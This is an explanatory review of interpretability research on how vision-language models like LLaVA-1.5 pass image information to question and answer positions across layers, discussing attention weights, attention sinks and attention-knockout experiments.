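# How vision-language models combine image and question across their layers

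## How a vision-language model processes an image and a question

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. The models discussed here have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into a form the language model accepts. The language model, first trained on text alone, processes the converted vectors together with the question and generates an answer word by word.

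The language model does this in a few dozen successive layers, and researchers have tried to establish which layers do what. A recurring account is that early layers process the image, middle layers combine it with the question, and late layers work out the answer mostly in terms of language. Researchers agree on this outline more often than on which layers carry out each stage.

Much of the evidence comes from models that are now old. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA in April 2023, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described a stronger version, LLaVA-1.5, six months later. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented the model of that name between the two. Newer systems answer visual questions far better, but interpretability researchers keep returning to these models because both teams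 released the weights (the trained numbers inside the network), which lets anyone inspect the models and interfere with them, and because the design is simple. LLaVA's makers called it "perhaps the simplest architecture" of its kind, and a recent overview, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes it similarly.

### From photograph to image tokens

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, a photograph of a door and a bed and asks, "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" The correct answer is "Right". *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) includes this question in a test set drawn from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs.

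The first steps involve only the image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, the patches form a 24 by 24 grid, and each is 14 pixels wide. A large bed in the photograph may cover a hundred patches.

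The patches go into CLIP, a vision encoder trained jointly with a text encoder so that an image and its matching caption would receive similar vectors. CLIP is a transformer, like the language model, and has 24 layers. In each layer, every patch can take in information from every other patch. LLaVA uses the output of the second-to-last layer, which has one vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. Each vector therefore already reflects the patch's surroundings. The "early layers" of a vision-language model are the early layers of its language model, and the image has already passed through 23 layers of visual processing before it reaches them.

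The vectors then pass through the connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a small two-layer network. It expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the width of the language model's word vectors, and processes each patch separately. The resulting 576 image tokens enter the language model as if they were words.

LLaVA is trained in two stages. In the first, only the connector is trained, while the encoder and the language model stay fixed. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 captioned images for this stage. In the second, the connector and the language model are trained together on 665,000 examples of instructions with answers. In both stages, the training objective scores only the words of the answer. It doesn't specify how image tokens should be represented at any layer, so the form they take inside the language model is a by-product of getting the text right.

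### The 32 layers

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B is Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). Its input is a single sequence made up of a short fixed text called the system prompt, then the 576 image tokens, then the question tokens. For questions like the one about the door, LLaVA-1.5's makers append a request to answer with a single word or phrase. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last position in the sequence, called the answer position.

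At every position the model holds a vector of 4,096 numbers, and each layer updates it. The vector at position *i* after layer ℓ is the hidden state, and the update, in the notation that Zhang and colleagues and Neo and colleagues share, is a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here *a* is the output of the attention module and *f* is the output of the feed-forward network. Each layer adds both to the hidden state it receives. The hidden state is therefore a running total, and whatever an early layer adds tends to stay unless a later layer cancels it.

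Attention moves information between positions. Each position computes three vectors from its hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j* determines how much of *j*'s value flows to *i*. For a single attention head (each layer runs many in parallel and adds up their outputs) the calculation is

$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

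where *d*ₖ is the length of the query and key vectors, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and *M* is a mask that the next part explains. The matrix *W*ₒ converts the weighted sum back into the coordinates of the hidden state.

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time:

$$f_i^{\ell} = W_U\, \sigma\big(W_B\,(a_i^{\ell} + h_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

with two learned matrices and a simple nonlinear function σ between them. It can transform what a position holds, but it cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. This leaves attention as the only channel between positions, a fact on which a whole family of experiments depends: if information about the bed travels from the image to the word "bed", it travels through attention, and an experimenter can block it there.

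Each layer takes as input the hidden states that the previous layer produced, so each move from one token position to another takes one layer. Information can pass directly from the patches of the bed to the answer position in one layer, but going through the question token "bed" takes at least two. After layer 32, the model multiplies the hidden state at the answer position by an output matrix, which yields a probability for every word in the vocabulary. "Right" has the highest probability.

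Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare them by relative depth, which Ye, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ebb and Flow of Multimodal Focus*, define as the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B has a relative depth of 0.5, as does layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with 36 layers. This comparison assumes that the stages of processing stretch in proportion to a model's depth, which may not be true. Papers also number layers differently. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, count the input as layer 0 and the first real layer as 1, while *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts the real layers at 0. This difference of one hardly matters for a range of ten layers, but it does matter for a claim about a single layer.

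### The causal mask

Vicuna's makers trained it to predict the next word, and for that task a position must not have access to the words that come after it. The mask *M* enforces this:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The causal mask sets the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. This mask is part of the language model that LLaVA is built on.

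In LLaVA's usual input, the image comes before the question, so no image token can receive information from the question at any layer. If someone asks "What colour is the bed?" about the same photograph, all 576 image tokens have the same 32 states as they did for the question about the door. One could compute and store these states before the user types anything. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as "static representations regardless of question changes".

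This strictly limits how any claim about layers can be read. In LLaVA, the image tokens are the same for every question, so asking about a door does not change the tokens for the door patches. The model can use the image in a question-specific way only at text positions, meaning the question tokens and the answer position, which draw on the image tokens. Fusion, in the sense of combining image and question information in the same hidden states, can also occur only at those positions.

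The mask also applies within the question. The token "door" comes before "bed", so its hidden state can contain information about the door in the picture but cannot reflect that the bed is the other object being compared. The last word of the question, "bed", is the first position that can hold the whole comparison. The image tokens run row by row from the top left, so a patch can use information from patches to its left in the same row but not from those to its right. This restriction on image tokens probably limits the model less than it seems to, because every patch has already exchanged information with every other patch in CLIP.

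Image tokens change from layer to layer as they attend to one another and to the system prompt, and as the feed-forward networks transform them. This processing is generic because it has to work for any question that may follow.

Image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after them, but this restriction results from the models' design and can be removed. One way is to put the question first, which *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a question before the image changed the image tokens. A question after the image could not, and the small change measured in that case came from the system prompt. However, putting the question first lowered accuracy in most of the models tested, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything. This is a little surprising, because the original LLaVA was trained with the image placed randomly before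 or after the first question. Wang and colleagues instead changed the attention mask so that image tokens could attend to the question, which improved their models' scores.

### InstructBLIP's connector

InstructBLIP replaces LLaVA's small connector with a Q-Former, a transformer that Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *BLIP-2*. It starts from 32 learned vectors called queries (unrelated to the user's question), which collect information from the encoder's output through attention. The language model then receives 32 image tokens, compared with 576 in LLaVA, so the Q-Former has to discard a lot of information. In BLIP-2, what it discards doesn't depend on the question. Dai and colleagues also feed the instruction into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries and influences what they extract. InstructBLIP's image tokens can therefore depend on the question before the first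 layer of the language model, even though its Vicuna versions use the same causal mask as LLaVA. This earlier combination in the connector complicates any comparison of stages between the two models.

### Three senses of alignment

Writers on these models say that vision and language "align" at some layer, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the first sense, transfer, information moves from image positions to text positions. In the second, similarity, the vectors for an image and for matching text lie close together or share directions. *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as this kind of nearness in a shared space. It also uses "behavioural alignment" for answers that are true to the image, which is a property of the output and not of any layer. In the third sense, decodability, some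 method can read a named concept out of a hidden state. The method may be a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on hidden states, or the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an earlier layer to find the highest-scoring words.

Information can transfer from image patches to a question token even when their vectors are not similar. For example, the question token "bed" may attend strongly to the patches of the bed and take up their position in the picture. The attention module multiplies everything it moves by learned matrices, which can turn a vector that resembles no word into one that the text position can use. LLaVA's first training stage was meant to align image features with word vectors, but *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found the two far apart at the input of a LLaVA-style model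 trained with a newer language model.

Similarity can also occur without information transfer. The image tokens on the door might lie close to the word vector for "door" while no text position takes information from them, and the model outputs "right" only because that answer was common in its training data. Similarity also doesn't guarantee that the relevant fact is decodable. A photograph with the door on the right and its mirror image might both lie close to the sentence "a bedroom with a door and a bed", so their similarity to that sentence wouldn't show which side the door is on.

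Probe results mislead most easily when information is readable but unused. Because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, a probe might read "door on the right" from the image tokens at layer 30, long after the text positions have received the information they use. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found such cases in newer models, where some properties remained readable in late layers even though exchanging the image tokens there no longer consistently pushed the answer in the expected direction. Conversely, a text position may receive the door's location in a form that later layers can use but a linear probe cannot separate.

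Two experimenters may report different layers for "alignment" in the same model, without either making an error, if one measures transfer and the other measures decodability.

### The three-phase account

The usual account has three stages. In the early layers of the language model, the model mainly processes the image tokens and starts passing their information to other tokens, establishing what the picture contains, such as a door and a bed, and roughly where each one is. In the middle layers, the question tokens take in information from the relevant parts of the image, so the positions of "door" and "bed" come to hold information about the particular door and bed in the picture. In the late layers, the answer position gathers the result from the text positions and turns it into a word, using little further information directly from the image.

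Proponents of this account place the boundaries between phases at different layers. For LLaVA-1.5, *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (2025) places visual grounding in layers 1 to 4 and the integration of image and text in layers 5 to 13, so the middle phase ends about 40% of the way through the model. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026), which covers seven models, reports that fusion is largely complete only by layers 18 to 20. Zhang and colleagues report that general visual information already reaches the question tokens in the lower layers, where the short version of the account places only perception, and that information about specific objects follows in the middle layers.

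Other researchers reject part of this sequence. Ye and colleagues also find three stages, but in theirs the first is question-led and image tokens exchange information in the middle one. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the decisive fusion happens at the final layer in several models. Wu and colleagues doubt that "fusion" is the right word and argue that LLaVA translates visual evidence into language.

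Someone who defends the idea of phases can explain some of this by treating them as overlapping tendencies. That is the fairest reading, but it must still rule out some possible results.

The claim of early perception is that the language model's first layers do necessary work on the image. This is a stronger claim than that the image tokens are independent of the question, which the mask guarantees at every depth. It would count against the claim if the model still answered as well as before with all updates to the image tokens switched off in, say, the first eight layers. That would mean perception had already happened in CLIP and the early layers only passed its output along. Evidence that the decisive changes to the image tokens happen in the second half of the layers would also count against the claim.

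The critical test of the middle phase is to block the question tokens' access to the image in the middle layers alone. If accuracy stayed the same, then either the question tokens had already taken what they needed from the image in earlier layers, or the answer position was reading the image directly. A direct route would be stronger evidence against the account, which holds that image and question information are combined in the question tokens.

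The account's most specific prediction is about the late phase. Replacing the image tokens after layer 24 with those from the mirrored photograph, where the door is on the left, should leave the answer as "Right", because the text positions already hold the information they need. If the answer regularly changed to "Left", the late layers would still be using the image tokens. A probe that reads "right" from the image tokens at layer 30 would show only that the information is still there, not whether the model uses it.

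## Attention weights: how much each layer looks at the image

The easiest way to study where a vision-language model combines image and question is to record its attention weights, the *w*ᵢⱼ that set how much position *i* takes from position *j*. Every attention head computes these weights whenever the model runs, so researchers can collect them without changing the model. Several groups have plotted attention to the image at each layer, and their results seem to contradict one another. Some plots show it dropping sharply after the first layers, others show a peak in the middle layers, and one shows the model attending to text first and the image later.

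### Totals and averages per token

To measure a layer's attention to the image, researchers pick a position *i* (the querying position), add up its weights on all the image tokens, and average over the layer's *H* heads:

$$A_{\text{img}}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{img}} w_{ij}^{\ell,h}$$

Researchers average the total attention to the image over many examples. Dividing this average by the number of image tokens gives the attention per token.

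Two studies can correctly report opposite results for the same layer if one measures total attention and the other measures attention per token. Suppose that at some layer the answer position puts 40% of its attention on 576 image tokens, 20% on 24 question tokens and the remaining 40% on 35 system prompt tokens. In total, the image gets twice as much attention as the question. But each image token gets about 0.07% and each question token about 0.83%, which is 12 times as much.

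A high total also may not reflect a preference for the image, because most of the tokens are image tokens. If the answer position spread its attention evenly over all 635 tokens, the image would still receive 91% of it.

### A collapse after the first layers

The best-known early result comes from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs from captioning, question-answering and reasoning datasets, and recorded the attention from each word of the model's responses. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system prompt token. In the other 30 layers, the system prompt received 85% of all attention and, per token, 472 times as much as the image.

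FastV reduces the computation a model needs by ranking the image tokens after an early layer by the attention they receive and discarding the lowest. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, discarding half of the image tokens after layer 2 cut the computation by 45% with almost no loss in average performance.

Chen and colleagues suggested that a few "anchor" tokens collect information from the whole input in the early layers, so later layers can read the anchors instead of the image. The system prompt cannot play this role, because it comes before the image and the question, and the causal mask prevents it from holding information about either. The 85% of attention that goes to the system prompt is therefore not an indirect way of reading the image.

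*LLaVA-Mini* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2025) found a similar sharp drop in attention to the image in four LLaVA models. Image tokens received considerable attention in the early layers and much less in the deep ones, where over 80% went to "instruction" tokens. The paper concluded that text tokens absorb the visual information early and that later layers rely on those text tokens. However, its instruction category includes the system prompt as well as the user's question. Given the FastV figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, much of the 80% probably goes to the system prompt, so the 80% figure is weak evidence that later layers read image information from the question.

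Entropy measures how evenly attention is spread across the image tokens, and is highest when every token gets the same share. It was much higher in the early layers, where nearly all image tokens received some attention, than in the later layers, where attention was concentrated on a few.

Their strongest evidence came from removing all image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 in one block of four layers at a time (1 to 4, 5 to 8, and so on up to 29 to 32) and testing the model on GQA and MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding. Removing the tokens in the early layers destroyed the model's visual understanding, but removing them in the higher layers had little effect.

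The second result is good evidence that the late layers hardly need the image tokens. The first is harder to interpret because image tokens that skip layers 1 to 4 also miss four layers of processing, and the later layers may be unable to use them unprocessed. The damage therefore doesn't show that text tokens take in the image during those layers.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues then built LLaVA-Mini around this idea. It combines image and text in a separate module before the language model, which then receives one image token instead of 576. LLaVA-Mini performs comparably to LLaVA-1.5, which shows that a model can learn to combine image and text that early, but not that LLaVA-1.5 does so.

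### A peak in the middle

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, defined the visual attention ratio, which is the total attention to the image in a single head:

$$\mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y_k) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{img}} w_{j}^{\ell,h}(y_k)$$

Here the weights are those the model uses when it generates the word *y*ₖ. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 2,000 photographs, and the analysis looked at the words that named objects. When the named object was in the picture, the ratio stayed high from layer 5 to layer 26, counting from 0. It was also high in layer 0, but not in layer 0 of two other models, Shikra and MiniGPT-4.

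The ratio was lower when the model named an object that wasn't in the image. Summed over layers 5 to 18, it separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 74%, meaning that a randomly chosen real object scored higher than a randomly chosen invented one about 74% of the time (chance is 50%). Attention in these layers is therefore somewhat correlated with whether the answer is true to the image, but this doesn't show that one causes the other.

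This seems hard to reconcile with FastV, since both results concern LLaVA-1.5-7B during text generation. But FastV averages attention over all 30 layers after the second, which would flatten any peak in the middle layers. It also averages over every word of the response, and words like "the" and "of" probably depend little on the image.

*VScan* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured attention from the last instruction token, which is at or near the answer position, on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, total attention to the image was concentrated in the middle layers, and the early and deep layers attended mainly to text. *VScan* also tested discarding image tokens at different layers while keeping the average number of tokens the same. On GQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B did best when tokens were discarded at layer 16 or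 20, much later than layer 2, where FastV discards them.

### Text first, image later

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported what looks like the reverse of LLaVA-Mini's order. They studied six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families on four datasets that mostly require reading text in images. They ran each model for a single step, which predicts the first token of the answer, and measured relative attention per token, which is the average attention to a token of one type divided by the average over all input tokens. In the example above, an image token would score 0.44 and a question token 5.3.

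Early layers attended overwhelmingly to the question, and deeper layers gave relatively more attention to the image, but an image token received less attention than a text token at every depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image patches, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on the patches that contained the answer.

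Liu, Chen and colleagues also ranked the layers by how well their attention picked out these patches, on 100 examples where people had marked the relevant region. The best tenth of the layers in each model were as follows.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers for locating the evidence | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 0.44–0.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13–16 | 0.33–0.40 |
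| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18, 22, 24 | 0.64–0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 49–53, 55, 56 | 0.77–0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 0.50–0.68 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 0.56–0.94 |

The paper calls these layers deep, but in the two LLaVA models they are at or slightly before the middle. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this result therefore largely agrees with VScan's, and the two differ mostly in what they call the layers. In the larger Qwen model, however, the best layers are late, so a layer range found in LLaVA may not carry over to other model families.

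### Why the curves differ

The choice between total and per-token attention explains part of the conflict. *Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computed both for LLaVA-1.6-7B as it generated the first token of its answers to science questions. The image received more total attention than the text only in the early layers, but text received more attention per token in every layer. Researchers could therefore conclude that the model starts with the image or with the text, depending on which measure they used.

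But this choice cannot turn a fall in attention to the image into a rise. For an input of *N* tokens, of which *n* are image tokens, the relative attention per image token is

$$\frac{A_{\text{img}}^{\ell}/n}{1/N} = \frac{N}{n}\,A_{\text{img}}^{\ell}$$

The factor *N*/*n* is the same at every layer (1.10 in the example), so the two curves for the image have the same shape. Something else must explain why one group reports a decline with depth and another an increase.

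One explanation is the choice of layers to compare. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit a curve in which attention to the image starts high, drops, rises again around the middle and ends low. Comparing the first two layers with all the rest therefore shows a fall, while comparing layers 6 to 11 with layers 16 to 26 shows a rise. The high start may not mean much, because attention in the first layer is spread so evenly that the number of image tokens alone could produce it.

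The other explanation is that the papers measure attention from different text positions. The LLaVA-Mini figures average over all the text tokens of a given type that can attend to the image, including every word of the question, while VScan and *Seeing but Not Believing* use a single position at the end of the input. A question word such as "bed" may draw on the image in early layers, while the final position may do so only in later layers, after it has received information from the question. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simple object-naming task, information from the question reached the last few positions of the input before information from the image did.

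Jiang and colleagues found high attention to the image from layer 5 onwards in LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Liu, Chen and colleagues found little in layers 6 to 11. The first group measured attention when the model named objects in a long description, and the second measured it at the start of a short answer. Neither group tested whether this explains their different results.

The curve also depends on the model's design and the task. *SkyNative* (2026) reports that attention to the image drops quickly after the shallow layers in models with a vision encoder, but stays relatively high through most later layers in its own "native" multimodal model for satellite and aerial images. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) found that in models that can also generate images, attention to the image falls sharply in the late layers when they answer questions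 about images, but not when they generate them.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens attract attention whatever their content, which is a problem for all these measurements. Researchers first described these "attention sinks" in language models, where the sink is typically the marker that opens the text or a punctuation mark. One explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and placing the surplus weight on a sink is harmless.

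The system prompt's 85% in FastV's deep layers looks like a sink, so a fall in total attention to the image doesn't necessarily mean a shift from the image to the question. In the earlier example, the image gets 40% of the attention, the question 20% and the system prompt 40%. If the system prompt's share grows to 85% in a later layer and the others shrink in proportion, the image gets 10% and the question 5%. Attention to the image has fallen by three quarters, and the layer is moving less information from both the image and the question, but the image still gets twice as much attention as the question.

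Image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same irrelevant patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup". These patches lay mostly in the background, and their hidden states had very large values in the same two dimensions as the sinks of the underlying language model. Blocking attention to them had little effect on performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop.

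The reason lies in the attention formula, which gives the size of what position *j* adds to position *i* as

$$\left\lVert w_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j \right\rVert$$

A token with a large attention weight adds almost nothing to the attention output if its value vector is tiny. Kang, Kim and colleagues computed each token's contribution and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens, despite their high weights.

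Sinks are also common in newer models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention to the image were spread evenly. In seven of ten models, these sinks received about a quarter to four fifths of the attention to the image at the layer where their share was largest. Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, so a query that matched one also matched the other.

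The team then edited the keys to remove this resemblance. In the four models that have sinks and use full attention in every layer, the freed attention went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the attention maps changed far more. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the edit raised the share of cases where the image token with the most attention was on the object in question from 0% to 47%.

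Some sinks do carry information that the model uses. In most layers of Gemma-4, a position can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that image tokens act as sinks instead in these layers, and that the model uses their values, which are of ordinary size. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues that sinks passed on from the vision encoder are crucial to vision-language models.

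A patch's position also distorts its attention weight. In the VScan experiments, early layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more attention to patches at the bottom of the image. *ASAP* (2026) attributes this to rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token order that tends to lower the attention score between distant tokens. The bottom rows of the image are closest to the question in the input sequence. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same bias in the tokens that FastV keeps, and reports that some pruning methods do worse than choosing tokens at random or merging neighbouring ones. FastV's success therefore shows that many image tokens are redundant, but it is much weaker evidence that attention identifies the important ones.

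### From weights to answers

If the answer position gives an image patch zero attention weight at some layer, no information passes directly from the patch to the answer position at that layer. A positive weight means that information could pass, but it doesn't show what information the value vector contained or whether later layers used that information.

Researchers studying text models raised this objection in 2019. As *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens that received high attention often had little effect, while removing tokens that received low attention sometimes ruined the output.

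Kim, Kang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in vision-language models. They asked ten models to name the main object in a picture and repeatedly disabled the flow from image to text in random sets of heads. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the correct answer's score from which heads were still working, using its coefficients to estimate each head's contribution. A head's contribution did not necessarily follow its attention to the image, and recovering the model's performance took more heads when they were chosen by attention than when they were chosen by coefficient. Attention was a somewhat better guide to which image tokens mattered, but many tokens with high attention were unnecessary.

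*Seeing but Not Believing* reports the related finding that deeper layers attended more to the relevant patches than to the rest of the image even when the model answered wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues infer that the model perceived the evidence but failed to use it. That is possible, but the weights show only that the model attended to the right place. It may have attended to the right line of a receipt and misread the number, which would be a failure of perception. To find out whether the answer depends on an attention connection, an experimenter has to block that connection and see whether the answer changes, as attention knockout does.

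## Blocking attention: the route from image to question to answer

In an attention knockout experiment, researchers block some positions from attending to others at chosen layers and measure how much worse the model's answers become. Geva and colleagues developed the method in 2023 to trace how text-only models recall facts. Zhang and colleagues and several other groups have since used it on vision-language models to find where image information enters the question tokens and where it reaches the answer position. Most of these experiments support the order in the three-phase account, in which information moves from the image to the question and then to the answer. The results differ on which layers are involved, and for some tasks the question tokens seem to play almost no part.

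### How attention knockout works

The experimenter chooses a set *S* of source positions, a set *T* of target positions that may no longer attend to them, and a set *W* of layers where the ban applies. Suppose *S* contains the 576 image tokens, *T* contains the question tokens, and *W* contains layers 6 to 14. The mask from the attention formula then becomes

$$M_{ij}^{\ell} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j \in S,\; i \in T \text{ and } \ell \in W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

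The first line is the ordinary causal mask and the second is the knockout. Softmax turns the new entries into weights of zero and rescales the other weights to add up to one. If a head at the word "bed" puts 60% of its attention on the image, 10% on earlier question words and 30% on the system prompt, the knockout raises the last two figures to 25% and 75%. Some of the damage may therefore come from these larger weights rather than from the loss of the image's contribution.

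The rest of the model runs as usual. Image tokens still attend to one another, and the question tokens keep any information they got from the image before layer 6, because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. From layer 15 on, the question tokens can attend to the image again.

Zhang and colleagues measure the damage as the relative change in the probability of the answer word, where *p*₁ is its probability in the intact model and *p*₂ its probability under the block:

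$$\Delta = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of "Right" falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the change is −60%. "Right" may still be the most likely word, so a 60% loss on this measure doesn't mean the model gets 60% of the questions wrong.

Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which applies knockout to robot-control models, blocks several adjacent layers at once because information can bypass a single blocked layer. Zhang and colleagues block a window of nine layers centred on each layer ℓ in turn. The result they plot at layer 10 therefore comes from blocking layers 6 to 14, almost a quarter of a 40-layer model.

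### Two transfers from the image to the question

Zhang and colleagues studied four models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 8B. The 13B model has 40 layers and the others have 32. The questions came from six categories of GQA.

| Question type | Example | Number of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute, two options | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
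| Category, two options | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| Relation, two options | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Comparison of attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Logic about objects | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
| Position, open question | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

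They chose categories in which LLaVA-1.5-13B was right more than 80% of the time, and analysed only the questions that each model answered correctly.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image reduced the answer's probability most in windows centred on about layers 0 to 4, by roughly 60% on average. The drop was smaller in later windows, with a second, lower peak near layer 10. This second drop averaged about 21% for the two-option and position questions and less for the comparison and logic questions.

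The team then used GQA's bounding boxes to separate the patches containing objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first loss, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then specific information about the objects in the question.

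Blocking the question's attention to the image had an effect at similar layers for all six question types, although the size of the effect varied. Questions about what a door is made of and where it stands relative to a bed depended on the image at the same depths. If relations reached the question tokens much later than attributes did, the losses should have appeared at different layers. However, because attention was blocked across nine layers at a time, the experiment could have missed a difference of two or three layers. Knockout also shows only when information moves, not the order in which concepts become readable.

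I would not read too much into the size of the first loss.

The patches outside the named objects usually make up most of the image, and text positions spread their attention widely over the image in the first layers. Blocking these patches in those layers redirects a large share of the question tokens' attention, which could harm performance whatever the patches contain. Zhang and colleagues did rule out one alternative, that a few patches with unusually large vectors carry information about the whole picture. Leaving those out (about three per image) did not change the pattern. But the first loss was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and in the Llama 3 model the two losses merged into one, although the patches outside the objects still mattered earlier than the object patches.

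In *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, Yin, Si and Wang blocked attention from the instruction tokens (the user's text) to the image in either the first or the last five layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They tested science questions and questions that need outside knowledge. Blocking the first five layers changed the predictions most. As a control, they blocked randomly chosen tokens from attending to the image, which had only a minor effect, so the result depends on blocking the instruction tokens in particular. The control doesn't show whether predictions change because these tokens lose information about the particular picture or because their attention is disturbed.

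Kim and colleagues studied attention heads with a gentler intervention than blocking a head's attention to the image. They replaced the image's keys and values with averages from 100 other images, so the text tokens still received information typical of an image but not specific to that picture. With this method, the heads that mattered for naming the main object in LLaVA-1.5-7B were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early heads contributed little.

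These results would be consistent if the early layers mainly passed on what all pictures have in common, including the fact that a picture is present, because knockout removes that information and averaging preserves it. Neither group tested this explanation, and the results may instead differ because naming one object depends less on the early layers than answering a GQA question does. If the first explanation is right, the "general" information in the first transfer includes less about the scene than Zhang and colleagues suppose.

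### From the question to the answer

In the second half of the route, information moves from the question tokens to the answer position. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the answer position of LLaVA-1.5-13B from attending to the question, the answer's probability fell by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping the answer position from attending to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on the open position questions.

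To see when the answer forms, the team applied the logit lens to the answer position at each layer. The probability of the lower-case answer, such as "right", rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the model. It then fell, and the capitalised "Right" became more probable after layer 20. The model therefore seems to form the answer about halfway through and capitalise it afterwards, which fits the late phase of the usual account. The Llama 3 model skipped the lower-case step. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its reply begins with a line break, which may signal that a capital letter should follow.

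Some question tokens affect the answer more than others. In "wood or metal?", the options come at the end. Blocking attention from the answer position to the correct option lowered the probability of the correct answer, and blocking attention to the wrong option raised it. Blocking the rest of the question had only a small direct effect, because its information had already reached the options in lower layers. In the question about the door and the bed, the options come earlier, and blocking the correct one made little difference. The causal mask may explain this difference, since "metal" can receive information from everything before it, but "right" comes before "bed" and so can't reflect it.

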